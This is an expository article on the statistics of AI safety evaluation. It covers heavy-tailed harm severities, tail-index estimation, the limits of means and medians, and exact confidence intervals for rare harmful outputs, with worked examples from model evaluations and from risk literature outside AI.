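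Direct sampling supports the general pattern. When Llama-3.1-8B was sampled 100 times on each of 100 requests, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in the wording with the highest estimated risk. Part of the increase may come from changes in meaning, since at least one published paraphrase drops the user's stated intention to deceive.

A few cases can dominate an average even when no value can exceed 1. Suppose 999 prompts have a query risk of one in a million and one prompt has a risk of 0.5. The average is about 0.0005, and the single prompt accounts for 99.8% of it. A test that left out that prompt would underestimate the average by a factor of 500. The variance is still finite, so the average over randomly chosen prompts converges, but a reliable estimate takes many thousands of prompts.

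### Fitting the tail above a threshold

To measure how heavy a tail is, statisticians often set the bulk of the data aside and study the exceedances, the amounts y by which values exceed a high threshold u. For a wide class of distributions, the exceedances come closer to a generalised Pareto distribution as u rises:

P(X − u > y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ is the tail index. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law. As ξ approaches 0, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ), and if ξ is negative, the values cannot exceed u + σ/|ξ|. The running example, with α = 1.5, fits the formula exactly at any threshold. With u = 10, its exceedances have ξ = 2/3 and σ = 6.67.

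Real data fit the formula only approximately, so the choice of threshold is a compromise. A low threshold includes ordinary values that don't follow the formula, while a high one leaves few values to fit. With n values above the threshold, the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√n.

Two models could have the same average toxicity but different tail indices, so that one produced much worse outputs on rare occasions. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) looked for such a pair among four open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model completed 30,000 sentence openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*, and the Detoxify classifier gave each completion a toxicity probability between 0 and 1.

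Zhou set the criteria for comparing pairs of models before the main runs. The two models had to match closely in both mean and CVaR, here the average of the worst tenth of scores. Each model needed at least 500 exceedances, an acceptable generalised Pareto fit and an estimate of ξ that stayed stable when the threshold changed. The two estimates of ξ had to differ by more than 0.10, and their 95% intervals could not overlap.

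Estimates of ξ based on few exceedances can be misleading. Zhou compared Qwen2.5-3B with and without random noise added to its inputs. In a pilot run with 2,000 prompts and a threshold at the 95th percentile, the estimates of ξ were 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, an apparent difference of 0.28. But each estimate relied on only 100 exceedances, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. The pilot data had passed a goodness-of-fit test in every condition, so the test did not reveal the problem.

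The standard error also gives a minimum sample size. For two models with n exceedances each and similar tail indices, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of (1 + ξ)√(2/n). To detect a true difference Δ with 80% probability in a two-sided test at the 5% level, Δ must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n ≥ 2 × 2.8² × (1 + ξ)²/Δ².

With ξ near 0 and Δ = 0.10, this comes to about 1,570 exceedances per model. Only 5% of scores lie above the 95th percentile, so each model needs about 31,400 prompts. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many prompts. Heavier tails also require more data. At the running example's ξ of 2/3, each model needs about 4,360 exceedances, or 87,000 prompts.

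These numbers are a minimum. In simulations with known tail indices, Zhou's criteria, which require separated intervals and a minimum difference, detected a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time, however large the sample. They detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials with 1,500 exceedances.

The choice of threshold can also produce a false finding. Zhou tried five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. At the 97th, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 and their intervals did not overlap, so a report that used only that threshold would have seemed to show a real difference. But across a wider range of thresholds, Qwen's estimate varied with a standard deviation of 0.168, and the pair failed the stability test.

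### How the choice of scale changes the verdict

The larger sample did not fix a deeper problem with the pilot's estimates near 0.9. All four models appeared to have very heavy tails on the probability scale. Zhou then converted each score s to its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which removes the ceiling at 1. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9.

| Model | ξ on the probability scale, 95th percentile | ξ on the logit scale, 99th percentile |
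|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.907 | −0.004 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.976 | −0.055 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.934 | −0.099 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.210 | −0.179 |

A tail index of 1.21 would mean an infinite average, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1. The generalised Pareto distribution did not fit the probability scores of three of the four models. Most scores were tiny (Qwen's averaged about 0.003), so those above the threshold could spread over a wide range below 1, and over that range they probably resembled a power law. When Zhou raised the threshold to the 99th percentile on the same probability scale, the estimate for Mistral-Nemo fell from 1.21 to −1.01, because many of its highest scores were just below 1.

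On the logit scale at the 99th percentile, the fit was acceptable for all four models and the tail indices were about zero or below. The threshold changed along with the scale, so the logit may not account for all of the fall in the tail indices. The higher threshold also left only about 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the 500 that the protocol requires. With 300, the smallest reliably detectable difference in tail index is about 0.23. Only one pair of models matched in mean and CVaR, and their tail indices differed by 0.095. Zhou's results are good evidence against the heavy tails on the probability scale, but they cannot rule out modest differences between the models.

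Zhou overstates the logit result by describing it as the true tail shape. Taking logarithms turns any power-law tail into an exponential one. In the running example, the natural logarithm of severity exceeds t with probability e^(−1.5t), so its tail index is 0, although severity itself is heavy-tailed. The logit is the logarithm of the odds s/(1 − s), so the odds can be heavy-tailed even when the logit's tail index is near 0.

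The right scale depends on how much harm each step in the score represents. A toxicity classifier estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, so neither its probabilities nor their logits show which text would do the most harm. Zhou's examples include a fictional threat, a football fan's rant and a quoted argument, all with scores between 0.995 and 0.998. The differences between them are negligible on the probability scale, but on the logit scale the gap between the lowest and the highest is as wide as the gap between 0.5 and 0.69.

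Using a measure with no upper limit does not solve this problem. Zhou scored the same completions by how improbable their wording was under another language model, and the generalised Pareto distribution did not fit the scores for any model at any threshold tested. Examples from the extreme tail included fragments of computer code and website boilerplate, which are improbable but not especially harmful.

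### Open-ended quantities

Usage data from AI agents come closer to a true heavy tail. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two weeks of traffic on a commercial agent platform, with 11.7 million requests to language models in about 948,000 sessions. The median number of requests per session was 2, the mean about 12, the 95th percentile 76 and the 99th 250. The busiest 5% of sessions made 56.1% of all requests, and a group of 14.3% of sessions produced 86.0% of the output tokens.

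These percentiles give a rough estimate of the tail exponent α. Between the 95th and the 99th percentile, the share of sessions that are larger falls from 5% to 1% while session size grows by a factor of 3.3, so a power law would have α = ln 5/ln 3.3, or about 1.35. The concentration of requests gives nearly the same value. In a power-law tail, the busiest fraction s of sessions makes a share of requests proportional to s^(1 − 1/α). The busiest 10% made 67.9% of requests and the busiest 5% made 56.1%, which gives an α of about 1.4.

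The tail cannot continue this way indefinitely, because a session can make only so many requests in two weeks. If it did, the variance would be infinite, as in the running example. These few figures could also come from a lognormal distribution. Within the observed range, though, the sessions are about as unequal as a power law with infinite variance would make them.

Each request gives an agent another chance to do harm. If every request independently carried a one in 10,000 chance of a destructive action, the median session would have a 0.02% chance of at least one, and a session at the 99th percentile would have a 2.5% chance. Very long outputs can also be a problem in themselves. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a severe behaviour because of the computing resources they consume.

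Whether token counts are heavy-tailed depends on what is counted. *ServeGen* (2025) models input lengths in production traffic with a mixture of Pareto and lognormal distributions, but output lengths with an exponential distribution. In *TraceLab* (2026), the median output of a single coding-agent step is 252 tokens for Claude and 184 for Codex, and the 99th percentile is only a few thousand. The extreme totals come largely from sessions with very many steps.

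Token use can also vary widely between runs of the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight frontier models attempt each of 500 coding tasks four times. The highest token count for a task was typically about twice the lowest, but in extreme cases it was 30 times the lowest.

The best evidence on people affected and money lost comes from outside AI. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015) cites an earlier estimate of α ≈ 0.7 for the number of records exposed in a breach. When α is below 1, the mean is infinite, and at 0.7 the largest breach on record should be about 0.43 times the size of all the others combined. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) collects estimates of α from 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses at banks and from 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents.

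The number of records that can be stolen is finite, so an infinite mean here is a property of the fitted curve. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) fits the sizes of hacking breaches equally well with a lognormal distribution and with a power law truncated at a maximum. The lognormal has no upper limit, but the truncated power law does, so it cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The data do not settle which curve is correct. For planning, the strict label matters less than whether the next breach could be many times larger than any so far. Both curves allow this, although the truncated power law stops allowing it once the largest breach is close to the maximum.

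There is less evidence that AI-caused losses are heavy-tailed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, argues only that losses from agents "could become heavy-tailed". *RiskNet* (2026) finds that the number of news reports per AI incident follows a power law, but this number measures attention rather than harm.

### What remains unknown about frontier systems

Angell et al. and Zhou tested models with at most about 14 billion parameters, in single exchanges without extended reasoning. Frontier models are much more capable, often reason before they answer, and may work for hours with tools. Developers also add filters that can block a harmful answer after the model produces it. Better training and filters could push most query risks far below one in 10,000, but long agentic sessions give even a tiny risk many chances to occur. Outside researchers cannot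 easily tell which effect is larger, because the importance-sampling method needs access to the model's parameters.

The ChatGPT rates from Williams and colleagues concern frontier models, but they use only one response at each point in a conversation. They therefore estimate the average query risk in real traffic, but not how unevenly that risk is spread. OpenAI could measure the spread by generating many responses to the same conversations, since its simulation already generates one. The ChatGPT sample also excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's Codex coding agent and traffic from other companies' software, so it covers little of the long agentic work in which open-ended losses could occur.

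## When do the mean and standard deviation mislead?

The mean and standard deviation are most likely to mislead for open-ended losses of this kind. If the tail is heavy enough, the true mean and standard deviation are infinite. With a somewhat lighter tail, the mean is finite, but even large samples estimate it badly. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) calls the standard deviation and variance "not useable" under fat tails, even where they exist. This criticism applies to open-ended severities, but not to yes/no events and bounded scores, which make up nearly all published safety figures.

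### Infinite variances and infinite means

The moment of order p is the average of X^p. The mean is the first moment, and the variance is the second moment minus the square of the mean. For a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail exponent α,

E[X^p] = ∫₁^∞ x^p · αx^(−α−1) dx = α/(α − p) if p < α,

and the integral is infinite if p is α or more. The variance is therefore finite only if α is above 2, and the mean only if α is above 1. This is why the running example has a finite mean but no finite variance.

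Any sample has a finite mean and standard deviation, so calculating them does not show whether the distribution's own mean and standard deviation are finite. In the running example, the sample standard deviation typically grows as n^(1/6), so a sample a thousand times larger has a standard deviation about three times as large. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, check whether the moment of order p exists by dividing the p-th power of the largest value by the sum of all the p-th powers and watching the ratio as data accumulate. If the moment exists, the ratio goes to zero.

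Financial data often fail this check for the fourth moment, on which the precision of the standard deviation depends. Taleb found that one observation in 46 years of silver prices accounted for 94% of the sum of fourth powers. For normally distributed data over a similar period, the largest observation would account for about 0.8%.

### How slowly the sample mean settles

When the variance is finite, the error of the sample mean shrinks as 1/√n, so ten times the precision takes 100 times the data. Taleb (2018) explains in *How Much Data Do You Need?* that for α between 1 and 2, the error of a sum grows as n^(1/α). The mean is the sum divided by n, so its error shrinks as n^(1/α − 1). In the running example this is n^(−1/3), so ten times the precision takes about 1,000 times the data.

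A theorem of Marcinkiewicz and Zygmund gives nearly the same rate without assuming a power law. *Quadratic Speed-up in Infinite Variance Quantum Monte Carlo* (2024) uses it to get a sample size of order ε^(−p/(p−1)) for an error of ε, provided the moment of order p is finite for some p between 1 and 2. In the running example, p can be anything below 1.5, so the exponent can be arbitrarily close to −3.

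In his book, Taleb compares distributions from the stable family, to which sums of power-law variables converge. The middle column below shows how many observations from a one-sided stable distribution are needed to estimate the mean as accurately as 30 observations from a normal distribution with the same scale.

| Tail exponent α | Observations that match 30 normal ones | Data needed for ten times the precision |
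|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 30 | 100 times |
| 1.75 | 79 | 215 times |
| 1.5 | 737 | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | 1.88 million | 100,000 times |

A finite variance does not guarantee fast convergence either, though Taleb overstates the delay. The 2018 paper says that a Pareto distribution with α = 3 needs 543 observations to match the accuracy of 30 from a normal distribution with the same mean deviation. But the average error of a sample mean can never exceed the standard deviation divided by √n, and for this Pareto distribution, 114 observations are enough to bring that limit down to the average error of the normal sample.

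With heavy-tailed data, the sample mean also needs a much wider margin at high confidence. *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) compares guarantees for estimators when the variance may be infinite. The margin for the sample mean grows as a power of 1/δ, where δ is the accepted chance of failure, while the margin for some other estimators, such as the median-of-means, grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Cutting the chance of a serious overestimate from 5% to 0.5% widens a normal-theory margin by 57%, but it widens the margin in the running example about fivefold.

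### Why the sample mean usually falls short

The sample mean is unbiased whenever the true mean is finite, meaning that its average over all possible samples equals the true mean. Taleb's warning about a persistent small-sample effect concerns the typical sample, whose mean falls below the true mean. In the running example, severities above 100 supply a tenth of the true mean, but about 37% of samples of 1,000 events contain none of them, and the means of those samples average 2.70. About one sample in 200 contains an event above 3,420, which alone adds more than 3.4 to the sample mean. On average, the few large overshoots offset the many small shortfalls.

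For large samples from a one-sided power law with α between 1 and 2, the sample mean falls below the true mean with probability 1/α. This probability is two in three in the running example, and it approaches 1 as α falls towards 1. A company that estimates its average loss from a few years without a disaster will therefore probably underestimate it.

*Submultiplicative Glivenko-Cantelli and Uniform Convergence of Revenues* (2017) gives an even simpler example. A quantity equals 1/p with probability p and is otherwise zero, so its mean is 1 whatever p is. If p is one in a million, 99% of samples of 10,000 draws contain only zeros, so their mean is 0 instead of 1.

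Cirillo and Taleb use the term "shadow mean" for the mean that a fitted tail implies, including events more extreme than any on record. They studied 565 armed conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties, and scaled the casualties to today's population. Above a threshold of 145,000, the fitted tail index was about 1.59, which implies an infinite mean. That is impossible, since a war cannot kill more people than are alive. They therefore transformed each figure Y into

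Z = L − H log((H − Y)/(H − L)),

where L is the threshold and H is 7.2 billion, the world population. Z is close to Y for most recorded wars but has no upper limit. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to Z and converted the result back into a finite mean for Y:

E[Y] = L + (H − L) e^(αk) (αk)^α Γ(1 − α, αk).

Here α = 1/ξ, k is the fitted scale σ divided by H, and Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function. The sample mean above the threshold was 17.7 million casualties, and the published shadow mean was 36.9 million. Across six thresholds, the shadow mean was 1.85 to 2.88 times the sample mean.

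The size of this correction is very uncertain. Putting the published estimates (ξ = 1.59, σ = 497,000) into the published formula gives about 30 million, not 36.9 million. Moving ξ up or down by two standard errors, with σ fixed, gives 15 to 55 million, a range that includes the sample mean. Taleb's book, which credits its figures to joint work with Cirillo, has ratios of 3.3 to 3.8. A shortfall is likely on general grounds, but these data can't support a precise multiplier.

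For a simple Pareto distribution, Taleb likewise recommends estimating α first and then calculating the mean as α/(α − 1). This works better than the sample mean if the power law is right. With 100 events from the running example, though, a 95% interval for α runs from about 1.2 to 1.8, so the implied mean runs from about 6 down to 2.3.

### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no method can guarantee a useful confidence interval for a mean without some assumption about the tail. Replacing the sample mean with a more sophisticated estimator of the mean therefore does not remove the difficulty.

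Their theorem covers any collection of distributions that meets three conditions, which Chen (2023) sets out in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. Every distribution in the collection has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of at least one of them, and any mixture of two of them is also in the collection. If a method's intervals contain the true mean at least 95% of the time for every distribution in the collection, they also contain any other given number at least 95% of the time, so they are useless for locating the mean.

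The proof relies on a rare event that the sample misses. If a system's severity averages 1, adding a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome with a severity of one billion raises the mean by about 1,000, yet 99.9% of samples of 1,000 cases will not contain that outcome. An interval short enough to be informative about the original system's mean will therefore nearly always miss the altered system's mean. A rarer and larger outcome can raise the mean by any amount and is even less likely to appear in the sample.

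Assuming that the variance is finite does not help, because the set of all distributions with finite variance still meets the three conditions. The analyst has to assume a specific numerical bound. *Can we have it all?* (2025) obtains valid intervals by restricting the moments, and *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) does so by requiring all values to lie in a known range.

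Because severities are never negative, a sample can give a lower limit on the true mean. By Markov's inequality, the sample mean exceeds 20 times the true mean in at most 5% of samples, so we can say with 95% confidence that the true mean is at least a twentieth of the sample mean. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) studies tests that assume only that the data are nonnegative and work even with infinite variance. As Chen explains, this assumption gives no useful upper limit. A developer who wants to show that average harm is low needs an upper limit, and so has to assume something about outcomes that nobody has yet seen.

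### Yes/no events and bounded scores

Most safety measurements have a known range, so the theorem does not apply to them. For yes/no events, the mean is the harm rate p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so reporting the standard deviation as well as p adds no information. Writing GPT-5.4's rate of self-harm violations as "0.000037 ± 0.006" would wrongly suggest that the rate might be negative.

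Readers instead need the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimated mean. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged model developers to publish it with every score. For n independent questions, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean.

A bounded score also has a bounded variance. If a score between 0 and 1 has mean m, its variance cannot exceed m(1 − m), which is the variance of a yes/no score with the same mean. In Zhou's experiment, Qwen2.5-3B had an average toxicity of about 0.003 over 30,000 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the standard error is at most about 0.0003 and the 95% margin of error at most about 0.0006, even though the fitted tail index on that scale was 0.907.

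That margin relies on the central limit theorem, by which the mean of a large sample is approximately normal. Hoeffding's interval holds for any sample size and any distribution on [0, 1], but it doesn't use the variance, so with 30,000 prompts its margin is 0.0078, more than twice the mean. An empirical Bernstein interval also holds for any sample size, but it uses the sample variance, so its margin here would be at most about 0.0013.

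Dependence between questions can distort the standard error more than the shape of the distribution does. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller clustered the questions by passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Safety tests that reword one harmful request many times have the same structure.

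Small samples need different intervals. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of models whose true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The usual interval has zero width when there are no failures. With one failure in 100, it runs from −1% to 3%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

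The usual confidence intervals can fail for rare harms even with thousands of questions, a sample size Bowyer and colleagues consider adequate, because the number of harmful cases matters more than the number of questions. At 3.7 violations per 100,000 messages, a sample of 10,000 has a 69% chance of containing none, and the usual interval would then have zero width, with both ends at zero. Exact intervals for rare events avoid this.

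*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) extended the simulations to scores between 0 and 1 and ratings from 1 to 5, including data with many zeros. Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for yes/no scores, and recommends an interval based on the logit scale for other bounded scores. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the data, were too narrow in nearly every setting with fewer than 100 items.

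None of these intervals accounts for bias in the grader. In Arawjo's simulations of 1-to-5 ratings, false findings were most common when the AI judge and human raters scored between 0.80 and 0.90 on standard measures of agreement, which researchers often call "almost perfect". Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, in which people label a random subset of the items and the analyst uses the difference between their labels and the judge's to correct the estimate. In its simplest form, if the judge's average harm score is 0.04 and people score the same subset 0.01 lower on average, the corrected mean is 0.03. The interval must then include the uncertainty in the correction.

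### Only the mean gives the expected total

Multiplying the mean harm per use by the number of uses gives the expected total harm. This holds even when the uses are not independent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. At 3.7 self-harm violations per 100,000 messages, a billion messages would contain 37,000 violations on average. The median number of violations per message is zero, so multiplying the median by a billion would give a total of zero.

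Open-ended severities show the same difference. A thousand events from the running example have an expected total severity of 3,000, but a thousand times the median is 1,590. The means of separate user groups, weighted by use, also combine into an overall mean, but the group medians do not determine the overall median.

Heavy tails are therefore no reason to replace the mean with the median when the reader wants the total. Taleb criticizes robust statistics as strongly as the standard deviation, arguing that a measure may be insensitive to extreme events because it is uninformative, and that such measures do not help with expected payoffs. The true mean is still the right target, but under a heavy tail the sample average and the usual error bars are not reliable estimates of it and its uncertainty.

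Even a correct expected total doesn't predict the likely total. In the running example, the actual total is lower than the expected total about two times in three. If the mean is infinite, the multiplication gives no usable budget. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* makes the same point about expected shortfall, which regulators use to set capital reserves and which can also be infinite.

A cap on liability can make the mean usable again for whoever it protects. Suppose an insurer pays for each event in the running example up to a limit of 100. The payments have a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 5.4, so 1,000 events give a standard error of 0.17, and reducing that to a tenth takes the usual 100 times as much data. Someone else bears the remaining 0.2 of average severity, which comes entirely from events above the limit and is as hard to estimate as before.

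## What do the median and quartiles show when harm is rare?

If each harmless output scores 0 and each harmful output scores 1, the median and quartiles depend only on whether the harm rate is above or below a few fixed levels. The median is 0 if fewer than half of the outputs are harmful. The upper quartile is 0 if fewer than a quarter are harmful, and the lower quartile is 0 if fewer than three quarters are.

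Trimmed means have a similar threshold. With a harm rate p and a share t removed at each end, the trimmed mean is

(p − t)/(1 − 2t) for p between t and 1 − t,

and 0 for any smaller p. A mean trimmed by 5% at each end is therefore 0 at a harm rate of 4% and 0.011 at a harm rate of 6%. Winsorising does no better at 4%, because it replaces every harmful score with 0.

### Two models with the same summary

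Suppose a developer tests two models on 200,000 outputs each and finds 200 harmful outputs from one and 2 from the other. The table also includes a much worse model and one with no harmful outputs.

| Harmful outputs in 200,000 | Harm rate per 100,000 | Five-number summary | Mean trimmed by 5% at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | 24,000 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 100 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
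| 2 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The models with 200 and 2 harmful outputs have the same five-number summary, although their harm rates differ a hundredfold. The summary changes only between 2 harmful outputs and none, and that difference could easily be due to chance. A model with a harm rate of 1 per 100,000 has a 14% chance of producing no harmful output in 200,000 outputs.

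The median is resistant to grading errors, since a grader would have to misjudge almost 100,000 harmless outputs to move it from 0. But a real increase in harm would have to be just as large to change it.

The same problem arises in medicine. *Unusual Events*, a University of Texas web page on common statistical mistakes, gives the example of programmes to prevent low birth weight. Neither the mean nor the median birth weight shows how many babies are dangerously small, so the percentage of births below a threshold weight is a better summary. When AI outputs are already scored 0 or 1, the mean is this kind of percentage.

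### Measures of spread collapse to zero

The interquartile range and the MAD are also 0 for all four models. The MAD is 0 because each score's distance from a median of 0 is the score itself, so the median distance is also 0. Tukey's fences are both at 0, so they flag every harmful output. Analysts also can't express a score's distance from the median in units of the MAD, because that would mean dividing by zero.

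Statisticians call this kind of failure implosion, which means that bad data can make an estimate of spread arbitrarily small. The opposite failure, explosion, means that bad data can make it arbitrarily large. Rousseeuw (2019), in *Robust Statistics, Part 1*, defines the breakdown point of such an estimate as the smaller of the fractions of bad data needed to cause each failure, since analysts often divide by the estimate.

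The MAD's usual breakdown point of one half assumes that no values are repeated. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, give the general value as

max(0, 1/2 − Δ),

where Δ is the share of the data at the most common value. If 60% of outputs score 0, the breakdown point is therefore 0. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, show how little it can take with a sample of eleven numbers, five of which are 1.3. The MAD is 0.2, but changing a single value from 1.0 to 1.3 reduces it to 0.

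The same problem affects more sophisticated measures of spread. Rousseeuw and Croux introduced one called Qn in 1993, which uses roughly the lower quartile of the distances between all pairs of values. On normally distributed data it is 82% efficient, compared with 37% for the MAD. But with yes/no data, about half or more of the pairs have a distance of 0 whatever the harm rate, so Qn is 0 except in tiny samples.

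Davies and Gather also propose a modified MAD that does not fall to 0 so easily. It is the smallest distance λ for which the range within λ of the median contains at least (1 + Δ)/2 of the data, where Δ is now the share of the most common value within that range. When most scores are 0 and the rest are positive, the modified MAD equals the median of the positive scores, so it measures the typical severity of the harmful cases.

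A measure of spread that responds to a rare harm cannot also tolerate many grading errors. The modified MAD has the highest possible breakdown point of any measure of spread that scales with the units, but that is only about (1 − Δ)/2, or half the share of nonzero scores. For a model with 200 harmful outputs in 200,000, 100 wrong scores are enough to break it down, and with 2 harmful outputs, one is enough.

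### Exact intervals for a few harmful outputs

The harm rate with an exact interval is the useful summary for a rare yes/no harm. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. If a test finds k harmful outputs, the upper limit of the 95% interval is the harm rate at which k or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would occur only 2.5% of the time.

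For rare harms, the Poisson distribution gives practically the same limits. With 2 harmful outputs, we look for the expected numbers λ that satisfy

e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025 and e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.975.

The solutions are 7.22 and 0.242. Dividing them by 200,000 gives a harm rate between 0.12 and 3.6 per 100,000. The usual normal-theory interval would run from −0.4 to 2.4 per 100,000.

The CDC, the US public health agency, publishes a table of factors for calculating confidence limits on death rates based on fewer than 100 deaths. With 50 deaths, the limits are 0.74 and 1.32 times the observed rate. The same calculation gives limits of 0.12 and 3.6 times the rate for 2 events, and 0.87 and 1.15 times the rate for 200.

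The first model's interval is therefore 87 to 115 per 100,000, far above the second's. If outputs are independent, an exact interval for the ratio of the two harm rates runs from about 27 to 830. The first model is clearly much more harmful than the second, but the data do not establish that it is exactly 100 times as harmful.

### The rule of three

The upper limit of about 3/n for a test with no harmful outputs follows from the chance of finding none in n independent outputs, which is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

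p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. With no harmful outputs in 200,000, the upper limit is 1.5 per 100,000. This is a one-sided limit. The two-sided interval used above for 2 harmful outputs would have an upper limit of 3.7/n, or 1.8 per 100,000.

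*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower limit is always 0 when no harmful outputs appear. A clean test can therefore never show that a model is capable of harm, and a small one is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of a clean result on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. To support a claim that the harm rate is below 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 independent outputs with no harmful ones. For a rate below OpenAI's detection floor, one harmful message in 200,000, the developer would need 600,000.

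Kaur also measures how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose the harm rate is either p or half of p. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.

With 520 prompts, the factor is 0.07 if p is 1% but 0.77 if p is 0.1%, so the same benchmark is strong evidence against a common harm but weak evidence against a rarer one.

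*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* discusses how comparing or combining these upper limits can mislead. If one model has no failures in 1,000 outputs and another has none in 100,000, their upper limits are 0.3% and 0.003%, but the hundredfold difference comes only from the test sizes. Adding limits exaggerates the risk. If a test of 1,000 outputs finds no harm in any of ten categories, the ten limits add up to 3%, but the limit for harm of any kind is still 0.3% because none of the 1,000 outputs was harmful.

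These calculations also assume that outputs are independent, so a clean result is weaker evidence of a low harm rate when the benchmark contains families of similar prompts. Suppose AdvBench's 520 prompts formed 52 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between outputs in the same family. For such data, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own harm rate. Under this model, the upper limit on the harm rate after a clean result rises from 0.57% to about 0.82%. Putting a reduced "effective" sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which Kaur warns against, would give about 1.1%.

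The developer must also count the same thing in the numerator and the denominator. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur's exact interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response could therefore be from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, to 1.2%, if each produced five.

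### Medians that jump between levels

Many judges score outputs on a scale with only a few levels, such as 0 to 4. If harmful outputs are rare, the median and quartiles are still 0. A tiny change in the data can move a quantile from one level to the next when harmful outputs are more common.

*Robust statistics for rejection-sampling timings* (Bernstein, 2025) illustrates this with the number of flips it takes to get heads with a fair coin. The number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. The median is 1.5 by the midpoint convention, but the median of a large sample is about equally likely to be 1 or 2. An arbitrarily small share of contamination can also move the true median to either value, and the influence is infinite because the size of that jump stays fixed however small the share is.

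Bernstein concludes that the median is neither stable nor robust for such data. Its breakdown point is still one half, but statisticians value the median for its bounded influence, which depends on the data having no gap at the median.

The problem also occurs in eBACS, a project Bernstein helps run that measures the speed of cryptographic software. It had long published medians and quartiles, because interruptions to a computer can distort a mean. But some of the software repeats a random step until it succeeds. To generate one type of key, a program tries random matrices until it finds one that can be inverted. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.289, so 49.4% of runs succeed within two attempts, 64.0% within three and 74.4% within four.

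The second figure is so close to 50% that the sample median can fall on either side of the step. Bernstein's 93 timings had a median of about 270 million processor cycles, while the true median is about 320 million. If the number of attempts alone determined the sample median, it would fall on the lower side in about 46% of samples of 93 timings and about 12% of samples of 10,000.

### Stabilised quartiles

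To fix this, Bernstein replaces each quartile with an average over a range around it. The stabilised lower quartile is the average of the values between the 1/8 and 3/8 quantiles. The stabilised median averages those between 3/8 and 5/8, and the stabilised upper quartile those between 5/8 and 7/8. For the coin flips, the three numbers are 1, 1.5 and 2.5, and large samples reliably give values close to these.

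The stabilised median differed from the ordinary one by more than 1% in only 5,902 of about 2.5 million sets of timings from one computer. But the differences ranged from −21% to +40%, and the largest came from software that repeats a random step. Bernstein did not find the ordinary median more meaningful in any of the cases investigated.

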